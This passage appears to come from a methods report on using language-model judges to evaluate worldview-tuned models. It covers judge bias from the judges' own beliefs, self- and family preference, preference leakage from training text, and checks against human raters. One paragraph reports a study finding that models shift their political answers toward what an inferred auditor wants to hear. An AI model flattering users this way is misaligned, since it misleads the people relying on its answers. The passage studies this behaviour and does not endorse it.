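The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to assess only fit with the value statement. Judges can usually recognise a position when asked. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026), six models from six developers labelled statements and answers as left- or right-leaning, and 92% of the 3,107 labels matched the paper's own.

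Language models can have difficulty judging by an unfamiliar standard. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* tested whether 13 judges would follow a definition of safety that conflicted with their training. One altered definition made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made even neutral information about sensitive subjects unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. They were about as accurate with no definition as with the standard one, so they were probably relying on their own idea of safety even when given the standard definition.

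When the labels were "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts to follow the altered definitions, though they still did not follow them fully. The researchers attribute the difference to the strong associations that safety training gives the original labels.

The same trick is easy to try in a worldview test. The instruction can call the value statement "Text 1" and ask which answer follows Text 1 more closely, without using words such as "ethical", "values" or "aligned". It might help less than it did with safety, because the judge still has to read a statement it may disagree with.

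A tester can also remove the value statement and have the panel judge the same pairs again. If hardly any verdicts change, the judges may have ignored the statement, or it may match their own preferences. The tester can distinguish between these explanations by reversing the statement, for example to "Keep things up to date. Replace before you repair, even when the old one could be mended." If the judges still pick the repair answers, they are not applying the statement.

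### Panels balanced by political leaning

Another remedy is to choose judges with opposing views. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) partly did this by having four models rate the neutrality of articles about 1,394 politicians. The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5. All four rated Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, as less neutral than Wikipedia. But they disagreed widely about how many articles were neutral. Claude rated 25% of them neutral, while DeepSeek rated 86.9% neutral.

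That is fairly encouraging for paired judging, which only requires judges to agree on which of two answers goes further in a given direction. However, the study's prompt defined neutrality in detail, and removing that definition left 86% of ratings in a smaller sample unchanged. Vlahos and colleagues take this as a sign that their results are robust, but it could also mean that the judges were mostly using their own idea of neutrality, as the safety judges seem to have done.

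Finding language models with opposing views to serve as judges is difficult. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed 32 models on the same scale as 15 justices of the US Supreme Court, based on their decisions in real cases. The models clustered more tightly than the justices, and all were to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. A panel drawn from these models could include more and less liberal members but no firm conservatives.

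A model's leaning also depends on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models leaned left by default. They shifted right when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, eight times as far as they shifted left for a progressive Democrat. A value statement may give a similar hint about what the tester wants to hear, so a judge may lean differently in the comparison than on a questionnaire.

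Even a perfectly balanced panel would not recover the right win rate. In the example at the start of this section, one judge gave 80% because it agreed with the tuned model, and another gave 60% because it disagreed. Their average is 70%, but both would have given 75% if they had followed the value statement. Opposite beliefs keep the panel from favouring either model overall, but they still pull the result towards 50%, much as position bias does when the order is random.

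Balancing a panel between left and right is also irrelevant to many worldviews. A test about repair would need judges that differ in how much they like repairing things, which political questionnaires do not measure.

### Judges with personas

If suitable judges do not exist, the tester can create them by giving one model several personas, since personas change verdicts. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), 20 models made 432,000 decisions as jurors with different political profiles in controversial criminal cases, and the juror's ideology strongly affected the severity of the verdict. Personas also accounted for most of the variation in trust scores in one *EigenBench* experiment.

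A persona adds a belief to the judge, but the aim is to stop beliefs from affecting the verdict, so personas are more useful for testing a judge than for replacing it. The tester could have the same model judge every pair twice, once as someone who loves mending things and once as someone who likes to own the latest model, with instructions to apply the value statement both times. Win rates of 76% and 74% would suggest that the statement controls the verdicts, while 85% and 55% would show that a change of opinion is enough to override it.

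This test is stricter than necessary, since an explicit persona may affect a judge more than its ordinary leanings do. A pass is therefore reassuring, but a judge that fails may still be usable without a persona. The test does not measure whether such personas resemble real people with those views.

### Hiding names that trigger beliefs

Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, gave seven models descriptions of invented international crimes in two versions, with the aggressor and victim swapped, for example Russia and Ukraine. Claude Opus 4.5 scored how differently each model treated the two versions, from 0 to 15. To try to keep any opinions Claude had about these countries from affecting its scores, the researchers had it score some of the pairs again with the country names masked.

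Masking barely changed the scores. Agreement between masked and unmasked scores was 0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.99 when Claude scored the same unmasked pairs twice. Masking lowered scores for countries in conflict or political tension by 0.20 points more than for fictional countries. The study's main findings are gaps of 0.50 to 2.11 points between those real countries and the control group, so an error of 0.20 would matter little for most models but more for the one with the smallest gap.

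A second judge, GLM-4.7, gave scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude's but ranked the models almost identically. As in the encyclopedia study, the judges differed more in their use of the scale than in their comparisons.

Masking works well when a belief is attached to a name. For a religious worldview, a script could replace the names of the faith, its founder and its scriptures with neutral terms in the value statement and both answers. A large change in the win rate would suggest that the names had been affecting the verdicts. For the repair model, there is nothing comparable to mask, because the judge has to assess the recommendation to repair itself.

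### Two models with opposite worldviews

A more direct test is to tune two copies of the same model towards opposite worldviews and check whether the panel recognises both equally well. Researchers have already trained such pairs. *PoliTune* (2024), for instance, tuned small models to the left and to the right and scored both on one scale. This report proposes using such a pair to test a blind panel's verdicts on fit, which is not an established method.

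Graham and colleagues have come closest to running it. They tuned three copies of GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions, one on right-leaning answers, one on left-leaning answers and one on balanced answers. Four judges then rated the political leaning of the models' answers on ten other subjects, such as criminal justice and health. The table shows the average change in rating from the starting model, on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

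| Judge | Right-leaning copy | Balanced copy | Left-leaning copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| GPT-4o | −0.14 | −0.03 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.21 | −0.02 | +0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.22 |

All four judges detected both shifts but disagreed on which was larger. A tester relying on GPT-4o would conclude that the left-leaning training had worked much better, while one relying on Claude Sonnet 5 would conclude the opposite. Graham and colleagues therefore warn that comparisons of the two shifts' sizes depend partly on the judge.

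The judges agree much more closely on the distance between the two politically tuned copies, which ranges only from 0.36 to 0.42. They differ on where the starting model falls between those copies. This matters for worldview tests because the starting model is usually the baseline. A judge that places it close to one side will rate tuning towards that side as a small change and tuning towards the other as a large one.

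These were ratings of single answers for political leaning, so they do not show whether a panel would apply two opposite value statements equally well. To test that, a tester could train one copy of the starting model on essays in praise of repair and another on matching essays in praise of buying new. The panel would compare each copy with the starting model under its own value statement. If a judge follows its own belief in a share q of pairs and would otherwise pick the tuned model at a rate f, the two win rates are

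win rate for the worldview it shares = (1 − q) × f + q

win rate for the worldview it rejects = (1 − q) × f

The difference between the two win rates is q. With win rates of 80% and 60%, q is 20% and f is 75%, as in the example at the start of this section.

This calculation assumes that both rounds of tuning worked equally well, which is doubtful. If the starting model already leans towards repair, tuning it further in that direction may change its answers less than tuning it the other way. Unequal win rates could then reflect a real difference between the tuned models.

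Comparing the two tuned models with each other avoids this problem. The panel judges the same pairs of answers twice, once under the repair statement and once under the replacement statement. Suppose that, of 100 pairs, a judge picks the repair answer 90 times under the repair statement and the replacement answer 70 times under the replacement statement. It must have picked the repair answer under both statements for at least 20 pairs. Unequal tuning does not explain this, because a judge that follows the statements should reverse its verdict on every pair when the statement changes.

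The judge may still have preferred those 20 answers for their style rather than their position. Rewriting both answers in the same plain style, as described earlier, would help separate the effects of style and position. The value statements also need to be true opposites. Otherwise, an answer could partly fit both, such as one that recommends repairing the machine now and replacing it next year.

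The number of questions limits how small a bias the test can detect. If a judge picks the same answer under both statements for 17 of 57 pairs, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points between the two results. A 5-point gap would therefore be very weak evidence about the judge's beliefs.

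## Preference for a judge's own outputs and model family

A judge with no opinion on the question may still favour an answer because of which model wrote it. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output more than the output's quality warrants. Family preference is the same bias toward other models in its developer's line. Preference leakage occurs when the model under test was trained on text written by the judge or another model in its family, and therefore writes in a way the judge favours.

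Suppose a developer tunes a Llama model on essays Claude wrote about mending, then has a panel compare the tuned model with the starting model. The panel consists of a different Llama model, a Claude model and a Gemini model, so no judge sees its own output. The Llama judge belongs to the same family as both models being compared. The Claude judge is related to neither, but it may favour the tuned model for writing like Claude. The Gemini judge has no known connection to either model or to the essays.

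### Early evidence from news summaries

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised news articles from two collections. Each model then compared its own summaries with summaries by the other models and by people, without seeing who had written them.

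When two models compared their own summaries with each other's, the rates at which they preferred their own added up to more than 100%. If one model prefers its own summaries 60% of the time and the other prefers its own 55% of the time, they can't both be right about which are better. This was evidence of self-preference even without human ratings.

Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could pick out its own summary 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could do so more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, though the researchers acknowledged that this correlation did not prove that recognition causes the preference. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's preference on 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5's on 58% and Llama 2's on 89%.

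### Why a judge's win rate for itself proves little

A judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is the best one, so a raw win rate can be misleading. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this. Eight current models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing the models' names. For four of the models, the table compares the average rank each gave its own answers with the average rank the other seven gave them. The averages are calculated from the published results.

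| Judge | Rivals ranked below its own answer | Average rank it gave its own answer | Average rank from the other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Removing the grading criteria from the prompt left this gap almost unchanged, at 1.26 places, but in simulated consultations with patients it was only 0.5 to 0.6 places. Claude Opus 5 gave its own answers the highest win rate of any judge, but the other judges also put those answers near the top. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself a lower win rate but showed a much larger bias, ranking its own answers about three places higher than the other judges did.

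Models from the same developer also favoured each other. On average, the two judges in a family ranked that family's answers 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answers. If both averages weight all judges equally, they imply that a judge ranked its own answers about 1.4 places higher than outside judges did, and those of the other model in its family about 1.2 places higher. Most of the bias would then come from something the two models share, such as a writing style or an idea of what a good answer contains.

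The study does not establish that the outside judges were right. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so GPT-5.6 Sol could have noticed merits in its own answers that the others missed.

### Deserved and undeserved votes

Judges also make mistakes that have nothing to do with who wrote an answer. A model that gets a difficult question wrong will often have trouble judging answers to it, and may vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tried to separate such mistakes from self-preference.

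They started by dividing a judge's votes for itself into deserved votes, where its answer really was better, and undeserved votes, where it was worse. An answer key settled which answer was better on mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions. On open-ended tasks, other language models decided. If a is the share of pairs in which the judge's answer is better, d is how often it votes for itself in those pairs, and u is how often it votes for itself in the rest, then

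bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − d)

The first term covers pairs in which the judge wrongly preferred its own answer, and the second covers pairs in which it wrongly preferred the other answer. Suppose a judge wrote the better answer in 60 of 100 pairs, and voted for itself in 54 of those and in 16 of the other 40. It voted for itself 70 times but had the better answer only 60 times, so its bias is 10 percentage points.

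Earlier studies would have treated the 16 undeserved votes as a sign of harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues added a control. For each of the 40 pairs that the judge should have lost, they replaced its answer with another model's answer that had lost to the same opponent, and had the judge vote again. If the judge votes for the replacement 14 times, only two of the 16 votes can be due to self-preference. The other 14 reflect how hard the judge finds these questions.

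They applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, judge uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The clearest reversal was in the news summaries, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had supported their own inferior summaries about half the time but supported other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often.

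The remaining 10.4% of the bias was spread unevenly. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points and Qwen 2.5 72B by 19. More bias tended to remain in larger models. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the remaining bias was about zero for the smallest Qwen 2.5 models, 5 points for the 7B version and 12 points for the 32B version. The control removed nearly 99% of the bias on mathematics but less on open-ended tasks, with 79% removed on AlpacaEval and 68% on questions about truthfulness. A test of values is more like the open-ended tasks, so the control may remove less than 89.6% of the bias there.

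The control can also remove too much. Some of the replacement answers may have come from the judge's own model family, in which case the subtraction hides any preference the judge has for that family. The two answers are also "equally poor" only in the sense that both lost to the same opponent, although restricting the comparison to models of similar ability gave similar results.

Judge uncertainty could explain Qwen 3.8 27B's preference for its own medical answers, but not Claude Opus 5's or GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for theirs. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place each at 4.5 on average, so random errors pull an answer's average placement toward 4.5. The other judges placed Qwen 3.8 27B's answers at 7.0, so random errors would raise them and could easily account for its small bias of 0.3 places. The same errors would lower Claude Opus 5's answers and could raise GPT-5.6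 Sol's by only 0.2 places.

### Four families judge one another

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured family preference with a design closer to a worldview test, because the judges compared pairs of answers to open-ended prompts. The four families were Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family's judge compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw answers it had written.

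The difference between a judge's support for its own family's answers and its support for other families' answers mostly measures the quality of the answers, not the judge's bias. Across the four families, this difference had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the wins and the other families' answers 46.0% on average, a gap of 16 points. The Yi judge's gap was −0.4 points, which would suggest almost no bias. But the panel as a whole rated Qwen's answers the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so an unbiased judge would also have favoured Qwen's answers and would have given Yi's much less support than the Yi judge did.

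The correction is to hold the answers fixed and compare the judges:

| Family of the answers | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Lift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

The published lifts use unrounded figures. Qwen and Yi have the same lift, although they had looked like opposite extremes. The average over the four families is 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. The effect had the same direction in all 72 variants of the analysis, but its size ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing the Qwen judge from the panel lowered the average to 3.7 points.

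To check whether the judges were simply recognising better answers, Awuni and colleagues had three researchers in language processing compare 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them. They excluded one researcher under criteria set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. Adding the human verdicts to the statistical model hardly changed the estimated effect of sharing a family, which went from 0.370 to 0.382 on a logarithmic scale, so quality as people judged it did not explain the effect. However, the two raters agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48), so they could have missed small differences in quality.

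A better explanation may be that judges favour text they can predict easily. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so researchers can measure how well a judge would have predicted an answer. On average, judges assigned about twice the probability to tokens in answers from their own family as to tokens in answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this measure to their statistical model, the effect of sharing a family shrank by 61%, though it remained significant. They do not claim that predictability causes the preference, because good answers may also be easy to predict. They measured predictability only for the first 400 characters of each answer.

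Position bias was much larger than family preference in this panel. The judges reversed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places, and the Gemma judge did so on 78.8%. A judge that ignored order and picked its preferred answer with probability p each time would reverse its verdict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%, so the Gemma judge must have been responding to the order. Counting reversed pairs as ties removed this bias from the estimate, but it also removed any family preference on those pairs, so the 6.7-point estimate of family preference may be too low. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the lift was 21.1 points, though those pairs came disproportionately from the judges that reversed less often.

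The choice of judges also changed which answer won. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the two contestants gave a different result from a panel balanced across the four families for 18.5% of pairs. Family preference cannot explain all of these changes, because the judges are so unstable that any change of membership will alter some results. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed 2 to 13% of results.

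### What happens when judges see a label

Blinding can fail, for instance when a script leaves the author's name in a file. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how a label affects judges when writing style gives no clues. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, so their selections differed in content but not in prose. Each model repeated the task 30 times, and the models then rated all of the selections on a scale from 1 to 7.

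Without labels, most judges gave their own selections higher ratings on average. Chae and colleagues corrected for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that used two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings on every criterion. This reduced the difference to almost zero (0.003 points). Once the writing style was gone, the judges' tastes in stories did not produce self-preference, even though they were distinctive enough for a simple program to correctly identify the model behind a selection half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

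True and false labels both changed the ratings. Judges rated the same selection 0.43 points higher when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled as coming from "another language model". All ten judges showed this difference. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, Claude Opus 4.7 gave higher ratings to selections labelled as its own, GPT-5.5 gave lower ratings to those labelled as another model's, and six judges did both. In a follow-up with research proposals, labelling a proposal as the judge's own work raised its overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10 but slightly lowered its feasibility score.

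Real model names had a different effect in the medical study. When Ansari and colleagues labeled every answer with the name of the model that wrote it, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Judges may recognize their own work less readily from a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" than from the label "your own selection", or they may correct for an obvious conflict of interest. Judges still favored their own answers when the names were hidden, so blinding does not make a related judge neutral, but it is still worthwhile because it prevents explicit labels from shifting the scores.

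### Reducing self-preference

Some judges are biased against their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as judges on pairs of answers that two other models had scored nearly equally. It measured bias as how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders, minus how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from Meituan, favoured its own answers by 31 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was biased against its own by 23. Three of the 20 showed no significant bias. A judge's capability did not reliably predict its bias, since several judges that easily recognised clearly better answers still favoured their own.

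Yang and colleagues then had four strongly biased judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on most of the five won. This reduced the judges' self-preference by 31.5% on average. Much of that reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%, while the other three judges improved much less. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before choosing did not reliably help, which is consistent with Roytburg and colleagues' findings.

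For a worldview test, the equivalent is to have judges vote on each rule in the value statement. The evidence that this would reduce bias is indirect, because none of the experiment's five criteria concerned values. Leaving a biased judge out of the panel is also safer than relying on a better prompt to correct the bias.

### Training text from a judge's relatives

Preference leakage can affect a panel even when no judge belongs to the tuned model's family. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a pretrained Mistral model on each set of answers, and did the same with a pretrained Qwen model. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the resulting models against one another.

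The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%, the average is 50%. GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than that average. The score is the mean of this excess for the two teachers, which is also 20% here because Gemini's excess is the same.

With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with Qwen students. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama wrote so similarly that neither judge could favour its own student, but the experiment does not establish this.

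Leakage weakened as the relationship became more distant. For GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues replaced the teachers with other judges from the same families:

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Close relative (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 8.9% |
| Older relative (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 2.8% |

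Leakage increased with the share of the training text that came from the teacher, with no threshold below which it disappeared. It was worse for small student models, and worse for writing than for mathematics. The leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the teachers only chose between existing answers instead of writing them.

The judges did not need to recognise their students to favour them. When asked to identify their students, they did about as well as random guessing or worse. But a small classifier trained on the answers identified which of the three teachers a student had learned from with 82% accuracy, so the answers contained traces of the teacher. Rewriting the answers to remove those traces reduced the bias in some cases. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing distinctive style lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing distinctive formatting lowered it to 9.8%.

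Rewriting answers worked less well in a second test, which used answers with human verdicts. GPT-4's bias towards models trained on text from related models was 17.8 on a scale where 0 is neutral. Paraphrasing the answers did not reduce it (18.7), nor did a warning in the prompt (18.3). Adjusting GPT-4's scores using a separate set of examples lowered the bias to 7.3, but the tester must already know the size of the bias in those examples.

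The simplest precaution is to keep models that helped with training off the panel. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) used one model to supervise training and an unrelated one to evaluate the result. It notes that the two models probably learned from much of the same web text, and so may still share assumptions about society. Separating the models prevents the supervising model's habits from inflating the score, but it doesn't remove shared beliefs that could bias a test of values.

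### What this means for a tuned model and its starting model

The lift of 6.7 points comes from comparisons between different families, so a tester can't simply subtract it from a win rate. Family preference may be smaller when a tuned model competes with its starting model, because both belong to the same family and their shared traits favour neither. The preference matters only as far as tuning has moved the answers away from the family's usual style. If predictability drives the preference, a Llama judge will tend to favour the starting model, and the win rate will understate the effect of tuning. With an open-weight judge, the tester can check this by measuring how predictable each model's answers are to the judge.

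Self-preference arises only if one of the two models being compared is also a judge, as in *EigenBench*. It would raise the tuned model's win rate if that model is the judge and lower it if the starting model is. A normal panel can avoid this by excluding both models.

Preference leakage is the greater risk because it is likely to favour the tuned model. Only the tuned model learned from the new training text, so only its answers carry traces of that text's style, which a judge related to the model that wrote it may reward. However, the students in the leakage experiments had learned almost everything about answering questions from their teachers. A chat model tuned on a thousand essays will probably pick up less of the essay writer's style.

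The baseline tuned on neutral text can remove most of this bias if the same model writes both sets of essays. For example, if Claude wrote both the essays in praise of mending and the matching essays without the values, both tuned models' answers would carry traces of Claude. A Claude judge's preference for its own writing should then favour neither model.

A tester who wants to measure the leakage can instead have Claude and GPT each write a set of essays in praise of mending, and tune one copy of the starting model on each set. A Claude judge and a GPT judge then compare both copies with the starting model. These win rates are invented:

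| Judge | Copy tuned on Claude's essays | Copy tuned on GPT's essays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 80% | 70% |
| GPT | 72% | 74% |

The win rate averages 77% when the judge is related to the author of the essays and 71% when it is not. The 6-point difference is an estimate of the leakage. Differences in essay quality and judge generosity do not affect it, because each copy and each judge appears once in each average. The GPT judge's row alone would have given an estimate of only 2 points.

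### The origin of Brie's training text

Leakage is possible in the evaluation of Brie. closestfriend wrote the training examples in discussions with Claude, ChatGPT, Mistral and Kimi, and used no text from Qwen or Llama, the families of the starting models. The judges included models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies' models had helped write the training examples. Only Google's judges had no known connection to the training text.

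If leakage had strongly affected the scores, Google's judges should have favoured Brie less than the others did. For the Llama version, the 2026 panel fits this prediction, since the three related judges gave Brie an average win rate of 67.6% and Gemini 3 Pro gave it 56.1%. The 2025 panel contradicts it, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave Brie its highest win rate, 84.2%. Both panels judged the same answers, so the reversal must come from differences between the judges.

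Those differences make it impossible to isolate leakage. Each panel had only one unrelated judge, and a low figure from Gemini 3 Pro could mean that it tends to vote against ornate prose, whoever inspired it. With 57 prompts, the margins of error are also wider than any likely effect. Being related to a judge may not help Brie, either. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave one of the lowest figures in 2026, was also the judge most biased against its own answers in the study by Yang and colleagues, so a resemblance to Claude could have lost Brie votes.

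The effect would also depend on how much of the final wording came from each model. A writer who discusses an idea with Claude and then writes the passage alone passes on less of Claude's style than one who edits Claude's draft. To test whether leakage affected Brie's scores, closestfriend could write a second set of examples on the same subjects with Gemini as the only partner, and tune another copy of the starting model on them. Judges from all three companies could then compare both tuned models with the starting model.

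## Checking the panel against human raters

Comparing judges with one another won't reveal a bias they all share. To find such a bias, the tester needs people to judge some of the same pairs, and the result depends partly on who those people are.

### Whose judgment counts

For a test of a Catholic worldview, the tester could recruit practising Catholics, theologians or members of the general public. Practising Catholics can tell whether an answer expresses the outlook as believers live it and may notice what it leaves out, but they may vote for the answer they find more moving. Theologians can check an answer against doctrine and know where Catholic thinkers differ, but they may reward a precision that few believers would recognise. Members of the general public can show whether ordinary readers notice a difference between the two answers, but not whether either is faithful to Catholicism.

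Judges apply a written value statement, so the tester needs to check whether they apply it as people would and whether it describes the worldview correctly. Any careful reader can help with the first check, but the second requires people who hold the worldview or study it. For example, strangers could judge which answer about a washing machine better fits "Keep things in use". Volunteers at a repair workshop might object that the statement leaves out learning to mend things yourself, and a panel could apply the statement perfectly without exposing that gap.

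*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) recommends using experts where possible, and at least three raters, because two people who disagree provide no consensus. If only one expert is available, it suggests also recruiting non-experts and testing whether the judge matches the expert more closely than the non-experts do. A tester with one theologian and three lay readers could use this method.

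Raters may disagree because one of them missed a sentence, or because the statement supports both answers, as with the town hall that could become a museum or flats. The tester can ask each rater for a one-sentence reason, correct the misreadings and keep the reasoned disagreements, which a majority vote would hide. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) measures how harmful people consider something separately from how far they agree about it. A worldview test could likewise report which answer people preferred and how evenly they split.

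A minority of raters may also have noticed something the majority missed. Calderon and colleagues note, for example, that often only one sensitive rater recognises hate speech, and they suggest giving such votes more weight. In the Catholic test, a single rater might spot a phrase that belongs to a different denomination.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge and a person pick the same answer. It can be high simply because both usually pick the tuned model. Suppose a judge and a person each assess the same 100 pairs:

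| | Person picks tuned | Person picks starting |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge picks tuned** | 84 | 6 |
| **Judge picks starting** | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 88 pairs. But each picks the tuned model 90% of the time, so they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they fill:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

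Here kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. The judge agreed with the person on only four of the ten pairs in which the person preferred the starting model. A judge that always picked the tuned model would have a raw agreement of 90% but a kappa of zero. If the judge and the person had each picked each model half the time, 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

Kappa does not measure whether the win rate is right, either. In the table, the disagreements cancel out and both win rates are 90%. If the judge had instead picked the tuned model in all 12 disagreements, raw agreement would still be 88% and kappa would rise to 0.57, but the judge's win rate of 90% would be 12 points higher than the person's. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove more generally, in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, that if a judge agrees with the correct verdicts at a rate r, its win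 rate can be wrong by as much as 1 − r in either direction. GPT-4's well-known 85% agreement with people therefore allows an error of up to 15 points. A tester should publish the whole two-by-two table, which shows the direction of the errors.

### Three kinds of agreement

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured how well model judges agree with one another and with people, and how well people agree with one another. The researchers used 42 judges: 15 existing models and 27 variants that they had fine-tuned or given extra examples. The human ratings covered two sets of answers in Indian languages.

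One set had 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight languages. Three people had rated each answer separately, so all three kinds of agreement could be measured. Only five of the 42 judges rated this set: DeepSeek R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives average correlations between pairs of raters.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
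|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations (invented information) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality (meeting checkable requirements) | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the first two criteria, the model judges agreed with one another about as well as the human raters did, but they agreed much less with the human raters. A tester who saw only the judges' scores would not notice this problem. On task quality, where a rater can check whether the answer did what the question required, most of the gap between the two kinds of agreement disappeared.

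Mukherjee and colleagues describe the first two criteria as subjective and task quality as objective. Calling hallucinations subjective is debatable, since a rater can in principle look up whether a claim is true. They also acknowledge that task quality is their only objective criterion. The contrast is clear in their data, but it is weak evidence for a general rule about subjective and objective questions.

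The other set contained medical advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and part of it used paired comparisons. On 2,430 pairs, with "not sure" as a third option, the average kappa was 0.445 between two judges and 0.128 between a judge and the human verdict. This is the closest of their tests to a blind panel. But the data merged 15 people's labels into a single set, so nobody can tell how well they agreed. If they often disagreed, even an excellent judge would have had a low kappa against the human verdict.

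### Giving judges and people the same target

A tester can easily make a judge look better than a person by accident, by comparing the judge with the average of three people but each person with only one other person. The average is an easier target because individual quirks partly cancel out. On task quality, using the average raised the same judges' correlation with people from 0.418 to 0.519, which is above the 0.474 between two people.

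To make the comparison fair, Mukherjee and colleagues left out one human rater at a time, averaged the ratings of the other two, and compared both the judge and the left-out rater with that average. They report the results as angles, which can be converted to correlations by taking the cosine. On task quality, the correlation was 0.49 for a typical judge and 0.55 for a left-out rater. The figures were 0.25 and 0.43 for linguistic acceptability, and 0.29 and 0.44 for hallucinations.

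A tester can do the same with the share of matching verdicts in a paired test. This requires at least three people to judge each pair blind, using the same value statement as the panel.

### Adding judges and training them

Averaging several judges helped, but each additional judge helped less. The last two columns of this table are estimates. Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolated the limit for an unlimited number of similar judges. The figure for five people is based on the correlations between the three raters and assumes that additional people would agree equally well.

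| Correlation with the average of two people | One judge | Five judges | One person | Unlimited judges | Five people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
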